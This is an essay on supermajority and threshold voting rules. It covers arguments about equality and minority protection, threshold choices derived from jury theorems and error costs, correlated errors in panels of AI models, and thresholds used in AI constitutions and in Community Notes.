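Defenders of supermajority rules usually have in mind a minority that already has what it needs and fears losing it. McGann objects that a minority that suffers under the present law has to find allies to change it, and that the higher the threshold, the more allies it needs. Vermeule summarises this objection in *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, his review of Schwartzberg's book in The New Republic.

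A higher threshold can hurt even a minority that only wants a say. Suppose the hundred voters form blocs of 40, 40 and 20. Under simple majority, any two blocs can pass a measure, so each large bloc has a reason to seek the small one's support. Under a two-thirds rule, a measure passes only if both large blocs support it, so the small bloc's votes never affect the outcome.

McGann goes further and argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority more than any other rule does. On this argument, someone who doesn't know what position they will occupy should judge a rule by the worst policy it could leave them stuck with, meaning one that no coalition including them has the votes to replace. A higher threshold can add such policies but can't remove any.

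The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a low threshold makes good policies easier to repeal too. The reasoning also depends on shifting alliances. If 60 of 100 voters always vote together, the other 40 have nobody to ally with, but a two-thirds rule would at least let them block the repeal of a law they like.

Przeworski cites McGann for evidence that legislatures with one chamber, no outside veto and no constitutional review do not seem more prone to violate rights, and gives Sweden as an example. He adds that property owners are the minority with the most to fear from majority rule. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence, since people may see less need for vetoes where rights are already secure. But they do count against the belief that minorities are helpless without vetoes.

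Schwartzberg's objection concerns respect, and she bases it on the history of voting. Early assemblies often decided by shouting. Counting each person's vote began among elites, whose individual judgments seemed worth recording, and democratic Athens extended that recognition to ordinary citizens, at least in some settings. Supermajority rules came later, in the medieval Church, where the electors of a pope could no longer count on unanimity and allowed for a few mistaken votes. These rules were meant to make decisions easier than under unanimity. In the last two centuries, people have mainly used them instead to make decisions harder than under simple majority.

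Schwartzberg draws from this history the principle that a democracy should presume its citizens' judgments to be of equal merit, including their judgments of their own interests. She thinks a supermajority rule weighs those judgments unequally, which she considers an affront to citizens' dignity. Vermeule concedes that such a rule treats voters equally before the vote, because anyone may turn out to belong to the blocking minority. But after the vote, everybody can see that a smaller number has beaten a larger one. He also thinks that in practice people usually know beforehand whom the rule will help, and he compares the equality it offers to the equal right of rich and poor to sleep under the bridges of Paris.

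This argument is persuasive about the Senate, where both sides know who is defending what, but as a general principle it has the same gap as step 3. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote against a motion offsets about two votes for it, so the rule gives judgments unequal weight. That weight depends on the judgment, however, and anyone who switches from supporting a motion to opposing it gets the greater weight. Similarly, when a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's doubt can block a conviction the other eleven are certain about, and this doesn't disrespect the eleven.

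Schwartzberg accepts that example. In the chapter *Equality, Majority Rule, and Supermajorities* (2013), she credits Rousseau and Condorcet with the insight that a bias towards innocence or liberty can be valuable where a mistaken decision would be grave. She objects to the general use of supermajority rules to protect the vulnerable, since a threshold takes no account of who the blocking minority is. That minority may be powerful, and a vulnerable group may be too small to block anything. In a 2024 interview with Bullock and Long, she proposes instead giving a particular group a veto over particular decisions, such as an Indigenous people's veto over decisions about its water rights. Such a veto openly abandons anonymity for a stated reason, and it protects the intended group.

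### Replies from the defenders

In *Law & Liberty*, the legal scholar Michael Rappaport responded to the argument from May's theorem in Vermeule's review. Rappaport points out that supermajority rules keep anonymity, since everyone still has one vote. A rule that violates neutrality privileges an option, and that privilege needs a justification, but it is not in itself wrong. He also thinks people should judge democratic procedures by their results, and he calls the equality behind the opposing view "contestable and abstract".

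He and John McGinnis have offered such justifications. They argue that special interests disproportionately favour spending bills, so a higher threshold for new spending corrects an existing imbalance. They also argue that constitutional provisions should be of higher quality than ordinary laws because they are hard to repeal. The first argument depends on facts about lobbying, and it does not support a higher threshold for every change in spending. Special interests defend existing subsidies as keenly as they seek new ones, and such a rule would make those subsidies harder to cut.

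Rappaport also compares the group to a person who is prone to overeating and so makes it harder for themselves to decide to eat. The example shows that favouring one option can be reasonable. It shows less about equality, because the same person accepts the burden and bears it. In the group with forty cautious members, those forty deny the other sixty a permission they want. The comparison fits better if all hundred agreed to the rule before any of them knew which permissions they would want.

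In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, the law professor Eric Posner appeals to actual agreements of this kind. He observes that clubs, corporations and civic associations, which people join by choice, use supermajority rules almost everywhere, both for stability and to prevent a temporary majority from taking what belongs to a minority. It seems unlikely that so many people would agree to rules that insult them, so his observation counts against the claim that such rules are always an affront.

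Clubs' use of supermajority rules is weaker evidence about legislatures. A member who dislikes a club's rules can usually leave, while a citizen mostly cannot. Many members also accept the founders' rules along with everything else, and a high threshold can survive without majority support once it is in place, as Barberà and Jackson's example of ten members showed. Using supermajorities for some decisions, such as changing a charter, also does not justify using them for all.

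Posner also criticises Schwartzberg's own proposal for constitutional change, which she calls complex majoritarianism. It would require, for example, two simple majorities some time apart, so that people can reflect in between. He objects that this favours the status quo too, and he is right that it isn't neutral, because a change must win twice while the existing rule need only win once. But it favours the status quo much less than a two-thirds rule does. If each of the hundred voters has a 60% chance of supporting a change at each vote, two successive majorities approve it about 95% of the time, and a single two-thirds vote does so about 9% of the time. A delay mainly stops changes that are losing support, whereas a two-thirds threshold also stops changes that 60 people steadily support.

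### Who owes a justification

Rappaport and Schwartzberg disagree less about the burden of proof than their conclusions suggest. Rappaport accepts that supermajority rules need justifying, and Schwartzberg accepts that some can be justified. Przeworski sorts the possible justifications into three kinds. A group might reject neutrality because an option respects a right, because its members know on independent grounds that one answer is correct, or because one mistake is worse than the other. He insists that each reason supports an exception for particular issues.

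Anyone who defends a supermajority rule by appealing to rights has to explain why those rights should be open to a vote at all. If 67 people may not take away someone's liberty, a threshold of 67 is too low, and the matter should not be put to a vote. A supermajority threshold makes more sense when the members agree that a right deserves protection but expect that its wording or limits will sometimes need to change.

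Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. If the group were certain of the correct answer, it would have no reason to vote. Przeworski mentions God's will and expert opinion as possible sources of this knowledge, but a group whose members disagree about X will often disagree about those too. Evidence that everyone accepts but nobody finds conclusive is a better source. For instance, if ten careful trials had found that the assistant's advice harmed patients, the hundred might reasonably want more than 51 votes before allowing it.

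Prudence is the easiest reason to defend to people who lose because of it, since defending it doesn't require claiming that their judgment is worse. A supporter of X can admit that wrongly allowing dangerous advice would be worse than wrongly withholding good advice, and still think that the advice is good. But the members still have to agree on which mistake is worse.

Whoever proposes the default must therefore justify it with a reason that concerns the options themselves, applies to only one of them, and would still hold if the two sides changed places. The importance of the decision is not such a reason. A member who wants a ban as the default should be willing to say that it would be right even if their opponents benefited. When the same people will support the default every time, as in the group with forty cautious members, the reason must also be strong enough to outweigh the resulting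 inequality. A vague preference for caution would not justify letting 40 people overrule 60 on fifty decisions in a row, though a serious danger to patients might.

Simple majority needs justification too. It is the starting point because of the Rae–Taylor theorem and because it needs no choice of default, but the theorem's guarantee to each individual fails when a permanent majority wins every vote. A permanent minority then has grounds to ask for a share of the decisions or a veto over what concerns it most. A two-thirds rule gives it neither unless it has at least 34 of 100 members and the default happens to be on its side.

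## Deriving a threshold from the costs of each mistake

If the members agree on how much worse one mistake is than the other, they can calculate a threshold instead of picking a round number like two thirds. The calculation requires a question with a right answer, so suppose that X is safe if the assistant's advice does more good than harm and harmful otherwise. Suppose also that each of the hundred members votes for what they believe to be true.

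### Votes as evidence

The French mathematician Condorcet analysed juries in this way in 1785. In his model, every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and voters err independently, so once we know whether X is safe, knowing Ann's vote doesn't help us predict Ben's. Condorcet's jury theorem is that the majority of such a group becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

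The theorem concerns how often majorities are right in general. A group that has just voted 60 to 40 wants to know how likely X is to be safe given that particular vote. This is easiest to work out in odds, where 4 to 1 means a probability of 80%. If p is 0.6, a voter votes yes with probability 0.6 when X is safe and 0.4 when it is harmful, so each yes vote multiplies the odds that X is safe by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each no vote divides them by 1.5. Opposite votes cancel, which leaves only the margin d:

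posterior odds = prior odds × (p / (1 − p))ᵈ

The prior odds are the odds before the vote, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. If the prior odds are even, a vote of 60 to 40 gives posterior odds of 1.5²⁰, about 3,300 to 1.

The formula does not include the size of the group. List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, points out that a jury vote of 10 to 2 and an assembly vote of 504 to 496 are equally strong evidence, because both have a margin of 8. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply the formula to people who ask several AI systems the same question. If fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time, split 8 to 6, the majority answer is correct with probability 84.5%, the same as if only two such advisers were consulted and agreed.

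### From costs to a margin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* shows how to turn the costs of two mistakes into a required probability. Suppose wrongly allowing a harmful X is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding a safe one. If X is safe with probability P, allowing it has an expected cost of 9 × (1 − P), and forbidding it has an expected cost of P. Allowing X is therefore better only when P is above 0.9. In general, if wrongly allowing X is k times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the required confidence c is k/(k + 1). Equal costs give c = 0.5.

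Goodin and List supply the remaining step. When the prior odds are even, the required margin is the smallest whole number greater than

log(1/c − 1) / log(1/p − 1).

With c = 0.9 and p = 0.6, this fraction is log(1/9) / log(2/3), or about 5.4, so X needs a margin of 6. X is safe with probability 88.4% at a margin of 5 and 91.9% at a margin of 6. With a hundred voters, X therefore needs 53 votes.

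The two-thirds rule requires 67 votes, far too many on these assumptions. When X is safe, the 53-vote rule allows it about 94% of the time and the two-thirds rule only about 9%. When X is harmful, the 53-vote rule allows it about 0.6% of the time and the two-thirds rule almost never does. Even if wrongly allowing X is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the two-thirds rule has almost eight times the expected cost of the 53-vote rule. For voters of this accuracy, the two-thirds rule would be right only if wrongly allowing X were at least 430,000 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. If the ratio were nine, it would be right for voters barely more accurate than a coin toss, with p about 0.516.

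Requiring 90% confidence limits the risk each time the group allows something, but it does not mean that the group will make nine wrong bans for every wrong permission. That ratio, over many votes, depends on how many of the proposals are safe and how clear the votes are. The threshold also has to be calculated separately for each proposal, since the costs differ. Allowing advice about sunburn might call for a cost ratio of 2 and advice about insulin doses a ratio of 50, so this argument does not support a single threshold for everything the assistant may do.

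### A margin, not a share

A margin of 6 is a different share of the votes in groups of different sizes:

| Voters | Votes X needs for 90% confidence | As a share | Confidence if exactly two thirds vote yes (rounded up to a whole vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 69% |
| 12 | 9 | 75% | 84% |
| 30 | 18 | 60% | 98% |
| 100 | 53 | 53% | over 99.999% |
| 1,000 | 503 | 50.3% | over 99.999% |

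*p = 0.6 and even prior odds.*

Two thirds is too lax for the panel of twelve and much too strict for the assembly of a thousand. Even a unanimous panel of five cannot reach 90% confidence. List gives the example of the German Bundestag, whose size has changed while its threshold has not. A two-thirds majority meant a margin of 134 among the 402 members of 1949 and 224 among the 672 members of 1994. Anyone defending the clause on grounds of accuracy would have to explain why amendments needed so much more evidence in 1994.

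High shares fail in large groups for another reason. If X is safe and voters are right 60% of the time, the share of yes votes settles around 60% as the group grows, so a two-thirds majority becomes less and less likely. List states the general result that a large enough group will almost never reach a share above p, even when it should. Dissent is also normal among good advisers. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two of them dissent in about 61% of cases. Requiring unanimity would approve a safe X only 12% of the time.

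*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an AI system that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system samples answers from a language model until one answer leads every other by a fixed margin of k votes. If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, the system would complete the puzzle without an error about a third of the time with k = 3 and about 99% of the time with k = 4. The rule treats all answers alike, and when none is far enough ahead, the system collects more votes.

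According to List, a share is the right measure only if the voters' accuracy p falls as the group size n grows, following the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−k/n)), where k is now a constant. With k = 10, voters are right 70% of the time in a group of twelve and 52.5% in a group of a hundred, and a two-thirds majority gives the same confidence of 96.6% in both. In effect, the group has a fixed amount of evidence, which is divided among more people as the group grows. Members of large assemblies may well take less trouble over each vote, but List does not claim that their accuracy follows this exact curve. If it did, the jury theorem would fail, and adding voters would make the group less likely to approve a safe X by two thirds.

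According to *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986), when voters differ in accuracy, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. A group that accepts the jury argument for a threshold therefore has a reason to give up anonymity as well, if it can tell who its better judges are.

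### When the argument names a default

With equal costs and even prior odds, c is one half, the required margin is 1, and the rule is simple majority. The jury model therefore supports a default only when the costs or the prior odds are unequal. Unequal prior odds can have the same effect as unequal costs, because X should be allowed when the prior odds times 1.5ᵈ exceed the cost ratio. If only one in ten earlier permissions of this kind turned out to be safe, X needs a margin of 6 even if both mistakes are equally bad. If nine in ten were safe, the prior odds would cancel a cost ratio of nine and leave simple majority.

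Prior odds must be based on information that the voters lack. If all hundred voters have read about the earlier permissions, their votes already reflect that record, and a higher threshold would count it twice. The status quo affects the formula only if changing it has a cost, which the group can add to the cost of the relevant mistake.

The required confidence leads to a trilemma like the one about minority vetoes. Goodin and List prove that no rule can have all three of these properties:

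- Both results need the same probability of being right.
- The rule gives a tie only when the two options are equally probable.
- The required probability is well above one half.

Suppose that allowing X and forbidding it both require 90% confidence, and the votes imply a 70% probability that X is safe. Neither option meets the standard, so the rule gives a tie even though X is probably safe. If there are a hundred voters, each right with probability p = 0.6, a vote of 51 to 49 gives 69% confidence. Every majority therefore meets a standard of 69% or lower, and only a higher standard can turn a majority into a tie.

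Civil and criminal courts deal with the trilemma differently. A civil court gives up the demanding standard and decides for whichever side is more probably right. A criminal court keeps the demanding standard for conviction, which legal scholars often put at about 95%, and gives up equal treatment by acquitting whenever the prosecution falls short. O. J. Simpson was acquitted of murder in 1995 but lost the civil case that the victims' families brought. A group that keeps both the demanding standard and equal treatment has to accept ties. If either result must be at least 90% likely to be right, the hundred voters would allow X with 53 votes or more, forbid it with 47 or fewer, and tie in between.

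Equal standards of proof produce equal thresholds only if the prior odds are even. If the odds are 3 to 1 that X is harmful before anyone votes, a 90% standard for both results requires 55 votes to allow X and 52 to forbid it.

### Voters who make the same mistakes

According to the formula, X is safe with probability 99.97% after a vote of 60 to 40. That is hard to believe for any real question that divides people 60 to 40, and the most likely source of the error is the assumption of independence.

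Jurors in a trial all see the same evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this breaks Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent, perhaps in every courtroom and in many expert panels. If a forged document misleads one juror, it will probably mislead the others, and adding jurors only makes it clearer what the document suggests. One could treat the votes as independent given the shared evidence, but voters with misleading evidence are then more likely to be wrong than right, so Condorcet's other assumption, that voters are competent, fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe this as a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence.

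Panels of AI models are an extreme case of correlated error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so using more accurate models may not make a panel more accurate.

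*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on a thousand items that a hundred people had labelled. The average correlation r between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), this gives the panel the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models cannot raise that number above 1/r, about 2.6. The panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

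The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked. No vote by this panel, even a unanimous one, could have given a user 95% confidence. Weighting the models by accuracy hardly helped. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between four and six independent votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because the human majority also defined the right answers.

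Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect the newer ones to differ more from one another.

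*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) is the most direct test of thresholds. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code, and collected 174,384 votes. They modelled each vote as depending on a hidden score, part of which all the models share. The scores had a correlation of about 0.6 between models of different families. The correlation was close to 1 between repeated samples of the same model, and a majority of three samples was barely better than a single sample.

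The Towers of Hanoi system succeeded even though it also sampled a single model, probably because its errors were of a different kind. Each prompt contained the strategy for the puzzle, so the remaining errors were mostly slips, which vary from one sample to the next. By contrast, a model that misjudges whether a program is correct tends to misjudge it every time.

In Li and Hai's model, correlated errors limit how accurate a vote can be, however many people vote. If every voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a simple majority will be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters. The share of yes votes also becomes informative again, because individual errors cancel out in a large panel and the remaining share reflects the common part of the scores, which further votes only repeat. In the model, such a panel needs about 89% of the votes for X,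 whatever its size, before X is safe with 90% probability. If the same voters were independent, a margin of two votes would be enough. A high fixed share can be reasonable for large groups whose members think alike, though the right share depends on how alike they think.

Correlated errors can even undermine the case for monotonicity. If models err together more often on harmful proposals than on safe ones, unanimous approval may be weaker evidence of safety than approval with a few dissenters. The rule that forbids X on suspicion of collusion when all hundred voters support it then seems less odd.

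To test which parts of the calculation matter in practice, Li and Hai also chose thresholds on half of the items and measured the losses on the other half, for cost ratios between 1/4 and 4. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by the costs, while wrongly assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.5, and allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.8. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but accounted for less than a fifth of the improvement. A group that knows its costs but not its correlations can therefore still do better than simple majority, at least when neither mistake is more than four times as bad as the other.

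### Disagreement about the costs

The calculation takes the cost ratio as given. Suppose all hundred voters have studied the trials and agree that X is safe with probability 80%. Sixty think the two mistakes are equally bad and vote to allow X. Forty think wrongly allowing X is nine times as bad as the other mistake, so they want 90% confidence and vote against. The formula converts this 60 to 40 result into a 99.97% probability that X is safe, although every voter puts it at 80%. The votes reflect values as well as beliefs, but the formula treats them only as evidence about safety.

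If each voter already votes yes only when 90% sure, a high threshold also adds a second safeguard against the same mistake. Voters may also change how they vote in response to the rule. List cites a model by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which requiring unanimity leads juries to convict more innocent people, and acquit more guilty ones, than several less demanding rules. In the model, a juror reasons that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and she treats their votes as evidence of guilt that outweighs her own doubts.

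The group could avoid these problems by asking for beliefs and costs separately, but it would still have to combine the cost ratios. If sixty members say a wrong permission is as bad as a wrong ban and forty say it is nine times as bad, the average ratio is 4.2. That requires 81% confidence, so an X that is 80% likely to be safe stays forbidden. The members could instead state how bad a wrong ban is compared with a wrong permission. Sixty would then say 1 and forty would say 1/9, for an average of 0.64, which requires only 61% confidence, so X is allowed. Whoever chooses the unit can therefore decide whether X is allowed, even though the members' views are the same. The median does not depend on the unit, but the median member is one of the sixty, so the views of the forty would have no effect and the rule would again be simple majority.

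## AI procedures that build in a default

Designers of AI procedures rarely ask people for cost ratios. They usually pick a required level of agreement and decide what happens to proposals that fall short. Some give reasons for their default, while others seem not to have noticed that they chose one.

### Which answers may an AI give?

So far the hundred voters have judged one permission at a time. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that decide which of several options, such as four answers to the same question, are acceptable. Each voter ranks the options and names the ones they accept. The result is a set of acceptable options, which may contain all of them or none, and choosing among them is a later step.

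The simplest rule is a threshold, under which an option passes if at least a fixed share α of the voters accept it. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones with four properties:

- Whether an option passes doesn't depend on the other options.
- It doesn't depend on who the voters are.
- Two options that every voter rates alike get the same result.
- An option that passes still passes if one more voter accepts it.

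The first property means that whether an option passes depends only on which voters accept it, and the second means that it depends only on how many do. The fourth implies that an option passes if that number reaches a cut-off. The third makes the cut-off the same for all options, since two options that every voter rates alike must pass or fail together.

The conditions resemble May's, except that they require equal treatment of different answers but not of acceptance and rejection, so the threshold α can take any value. With a hundred voters, 102 rules satisfy the conditions, ranging from "everything passes" to "nothing passes". These are the same 102 rules that never give a tie. Dong and colleagues think the right α depends on the application, and mention 40% and 90% as possibilities.

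They argue that exclusion should be the default because an option with little support has no democratic backing, and because individuals and minorities should keep the power to withhold consent. These are good reasons when other acceptable options remain. But if the group rejects all four answers, the AI still has to respond somehow, and declining to answer may be a response nobody voted on.

A threshold also ignores how strongly people object. If 45 of the hundred find an answer unacceptable, it passes a majority threshold whether they are scattered people with mild objections or a single community that ranks it last. So Dong and colleagues adapt the veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. It reverses the default, so that every answer passes unless some group blocks it, and larger groups can block more answers.

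A group of voters can block an answer if they all find it unacceptable and their share of the voters is greater than the share of answers that they do not all prefer to it. If there are four answers and the whole group ranks the same one last, they all prefer the other three to it, so they need more than a quarter of the voters to block it. With 100 voters, that means at least 26.

The veto core can let through an answer that every voter finds unacceptable. Suppose all hundred voters find all four answers unacceptable, 75 of them rank A first and B second, and the other 25 rank B first. The 75 could block B only if they made up more than three quarters of the voters. They make up exactly three quarters, so B passes.

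The approval-weighted veto core closes this gap by comparing the s objectors with the voters who accept the answer, rather than with the whole group. If the objectors outnumber the acceptors, they can block the answer however they rank it, so no answer passes unless at least half the group accepts it. The table gives the number of objectors needed to block an answer when a hundred voters choose among four answers and everyone else accepts it.

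| Other answers that all the objectors prefer | Veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Majority threshold | Two-thirds threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 26 | 21 | 51 | 34 |
| two | 51 | 34 | 51 | 34 |
| one | 76 | 43 | 51 | 34 |
| none | no number is enough | 51 | 51 | 34 |

With 100 voters and a two-thirds threshold, any 34 voters can block every option, but 33 cannot be sure of blocking any. Under the other two rules, a group's blocking power grows gradually with its size. Any s of n voters can be sure of excluding a share s/n of the options under the veto core and s/(n − s) under the approval-weighted version, because at most n − s voters can accept what they reject. These shares are 10% and 11% for 10 voters, 34% and 52% for 34 voters, and 50% and 100% for 50 voters. Small groups therefore gain little from approval weighting, while a group close to half gains a lot. Doubling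 everyone's veto budget would also guarantee majority support, but it would let 10 voters exclude 20% of the options.

The plain veto core can also violate monotonicity in a way that May's framework, with its fixed group of voters, does not cover. Suppose 26 of the hundred block an answer that they all rank last. Four more people join who also find it unacceptable but rank another answer below it. The 26 are now exactly a quarter of the 104 voters, which is too few to block the answer, so it passes because it has gained opponents. Dong and colleagues prove that the approval-weighted version never violates monotonicity in this way.

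They tested the rules on five collections of votes. One is CoVal, which OpenAI built using the prompts from an earlier survey about how its models should behave. It has 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethically difficult prompts. Participants ranked the answers and could flag any of them as unacceptable. Acceptance is therefore the default for each voter, since a person who flagged nothing apparently counts as accepting all four.

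On 50 of the 319 prompts, the majority threshold admitted an answer that a minority could block under the veto core. On 52, the veto core admitted an answer that fewer than half the participants accepted. These counts measure each rule by the other's standard, so they don't prove either rule wrong. But the choice between the two defaults matters fairly often, since each kind of failure occurred on roughly one prompt in six.

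The gap was wider in the other data. In all nine surveys from real elections, the veto core admitted a candidate whom fewer than half the respondents accepted, and in the median survey the least popular admitted candidate had 4% support. In 60 sets of hypothetical patients waiting for a kidney, the veto core failed the majority test every time and the majority threshold failed the minority test 37 times. The approval-weighted version cannot fail either test, and it admitted roughly as many options as the majority threshold.

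The choice of default seems less pressing for AI answers, because everybody accepted at least one of the four answers on 175 of the 319 prompts. An AI that used one of these unanimously accepted answers would need no threshold on those prompts, and looking for a fifth or sixth answer might raise their number. However, the majority threshold and both veto cores also admitted answers that somebody rejected on between 132 and 154 of those 175 prompts. Dong and colleagues propose an extra filter, which removes an option if a decisively better one exists.

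### Writing an AI's constitution by vote

Constitutional AI is a method of training a language model in which an AI judges the model's answers against a written list of principles, called the constitution. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the voters as 1,002 American adults who were familiar with generative AI and chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and each person voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on about 34. Each statement could be either written into the constitution or left out.

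The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by voting pattern, estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. They included statements whose product was about 0.723 or more. A statement with 86% agreement in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. One with 100% agreement in the first group and 72% in the second scores 0.72 and is excluded, although the overall agreement is also 86% if the groups are the same size. A "pass" lowers the score just as a "disagree" does.

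This is a much higher threshold than two thirds. If both groups agree at the same rate, 15% of the voters can keep a statement out by not agreeing with it. If all the voters who don't agree are in the smaller group, which had about a third of the voters, roughly 10% of the total is enough.

The 0.723 cut-off came from matching the length of Anthropic's existing constitution. That document contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly because a constitution of similar length seemed less likely to disrupt the training. The score of the last statement admitted became the cut-off. If Anthropic's constitution had been half as long, a public statement would have needed stronger agreement to be included. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point for the threshold. Such a cut-off also violates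 the first of Dong and colleagues' four properties, because whether a statement is included depends on how the others score.

When a statement fails, its opposite is not automatically adopted. The participants considered a rule that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither reached consensus across the two groups, so the constitution contains neither. If both sides of a question are on the ballot, the procedure is a kind of symmetric supermajority rule in which a tie means that the constitution includes neither side. What the model then does depends on the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues also left conflicts between the adopted principles to the model, and say that such trade-offs will need much more human input.

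Leaving a principle out can matter, as the hundred voters' question shows. One of the 21 statements the researchers started the vote with was that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, for example on medicine or law. None of the 75 principles in the final document resembles it, but Anthropic's constitution at the time included a principle against offering medical advice. If the company's principles had stood until the public agreed to drop them, the same votes would have kept that restriction.

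The two resulting models behaved differently on disputed subjects. The model trained on the public's constitution explained why the moon landing was not faked, while the one trained on Anthropic's declined to take a view. The public's model refused survey questions about politics more often. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the principles on impartiality, which had passed. An agreement to be impartial can thus indirectly determine what the AI does on questions where the public did not agree.

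Caputo (2026) objects in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the method is a form of majority rule that binds people who disagreed. It does bind them, but it isn't simple majority rule, because a bare majority could not add a statement to this constitution and a tenth of the voters could keep one out. The roughly 10% who opposed a statement that passed must accept the result, as must the 60% or more who supported one that failed.

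When OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, the existing text was the default and OpenAI set no number of votes that would change it. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a thousand people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts, and an AI applied the existing Spec to rank the same answers. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The company then turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others, and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". OpenAI's reason for keeping the final decision was that participants judged single answers and could not see risks such as mass political manipulation, which the company weighed in its internal review. That supports some kind of check, but it leaves open how much agreement would have been enough.

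Other designers fix the number of principles instead of the level of agreement each one needs. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn people's written reasons and values into candidate principles. It scores each candidate by how well it predicts people's choices or how central it is among similar statements, and keeps the highest-scoring ones up to a chosen number. No principle has to reach a particular level of support. Candidates are still excluded by default, but whether one is included depends on how it scores against the others.

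In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to record disagreement over the provisions that govern publicly run models, with Denmark as the example. A deliberating body marks each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision has a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing, with a record of who supported each. Anyone who wants a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group and not just to individuals, and concerns values and not facts. This creates a presumption in favour of "settled", which Beltoft and colleagues defend as a way to keep the body from avoiding hard decisions.

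The model still has to do something when a user raises a contested subject. Beltoft and colleagues say it can present the range of reasonable views, follow the main text unless the setting calls for a minority text, or abstain and refer the matter to a person. They would leave the choice to those who train and deploy the model. The second option makes the main text the default and the third makes inaction the default, so recording the disagreement only passes the choice of default to someone else.

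A single line of a prompt can also introduce a default. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a language model reads a group's opinions, labels each as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and writes a consensus statement. The prompt tells it to report agreement if more than t people agree and disagreement if more than t disagree. If exactly t agree and fewer than t disagree, it must report disagreement. With t at 50, a group of a hundred in which 50 agree, 10 disagree and 40 are unclear is reported as disagreeing. If 50 disagree and 10 agree, no special case applies and the result is "ambiguous". This violates neutrality in May's exact sense, and it looks like a drafting accident.

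### Fact-checks that appear only by agreement

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections or context to other people's posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's. An algorithm labels each note helpful, not helpful, or in need of more ratings. Only notes labeled helpful appear to the public, so by default a post appears without a note.

A simple majority of favourable ratings isn't enough to give a Community Note helpful status. From past ratings, the algorithm estimates a viewpoint for each rater and a slant for each note, and uses the match between them to explain as much of the ratings as it can. The note's score is the approval that this match doesn't explain, so a high score means that people with different viewpoints found the note helpful (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). A note with sixty favourable ratings from one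 political side and forty unfavourable ones from the other gets a low score. A note also needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status, and about five to be found unhelpful.

Such a system can treat political camps equally and still not be neutral in May's sense. Either camp can block a note, but neither can make one appear on its own, so each can protect a misleading post by its own people by finding every correction unhelpful.

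Notes seldom meet the threshold. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that among notes by human writers with at least ten ratings or a final status, 10.4% reached helpful status and 9.0% were found unhelpful. The other four fifths stayed undecided. If notes appeared unless raters of different views agreed that they were unhelpful, about 91% of these notes would have appeared. The share of all notes that become public is lower still, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that it had been broadly falling since May 2024.

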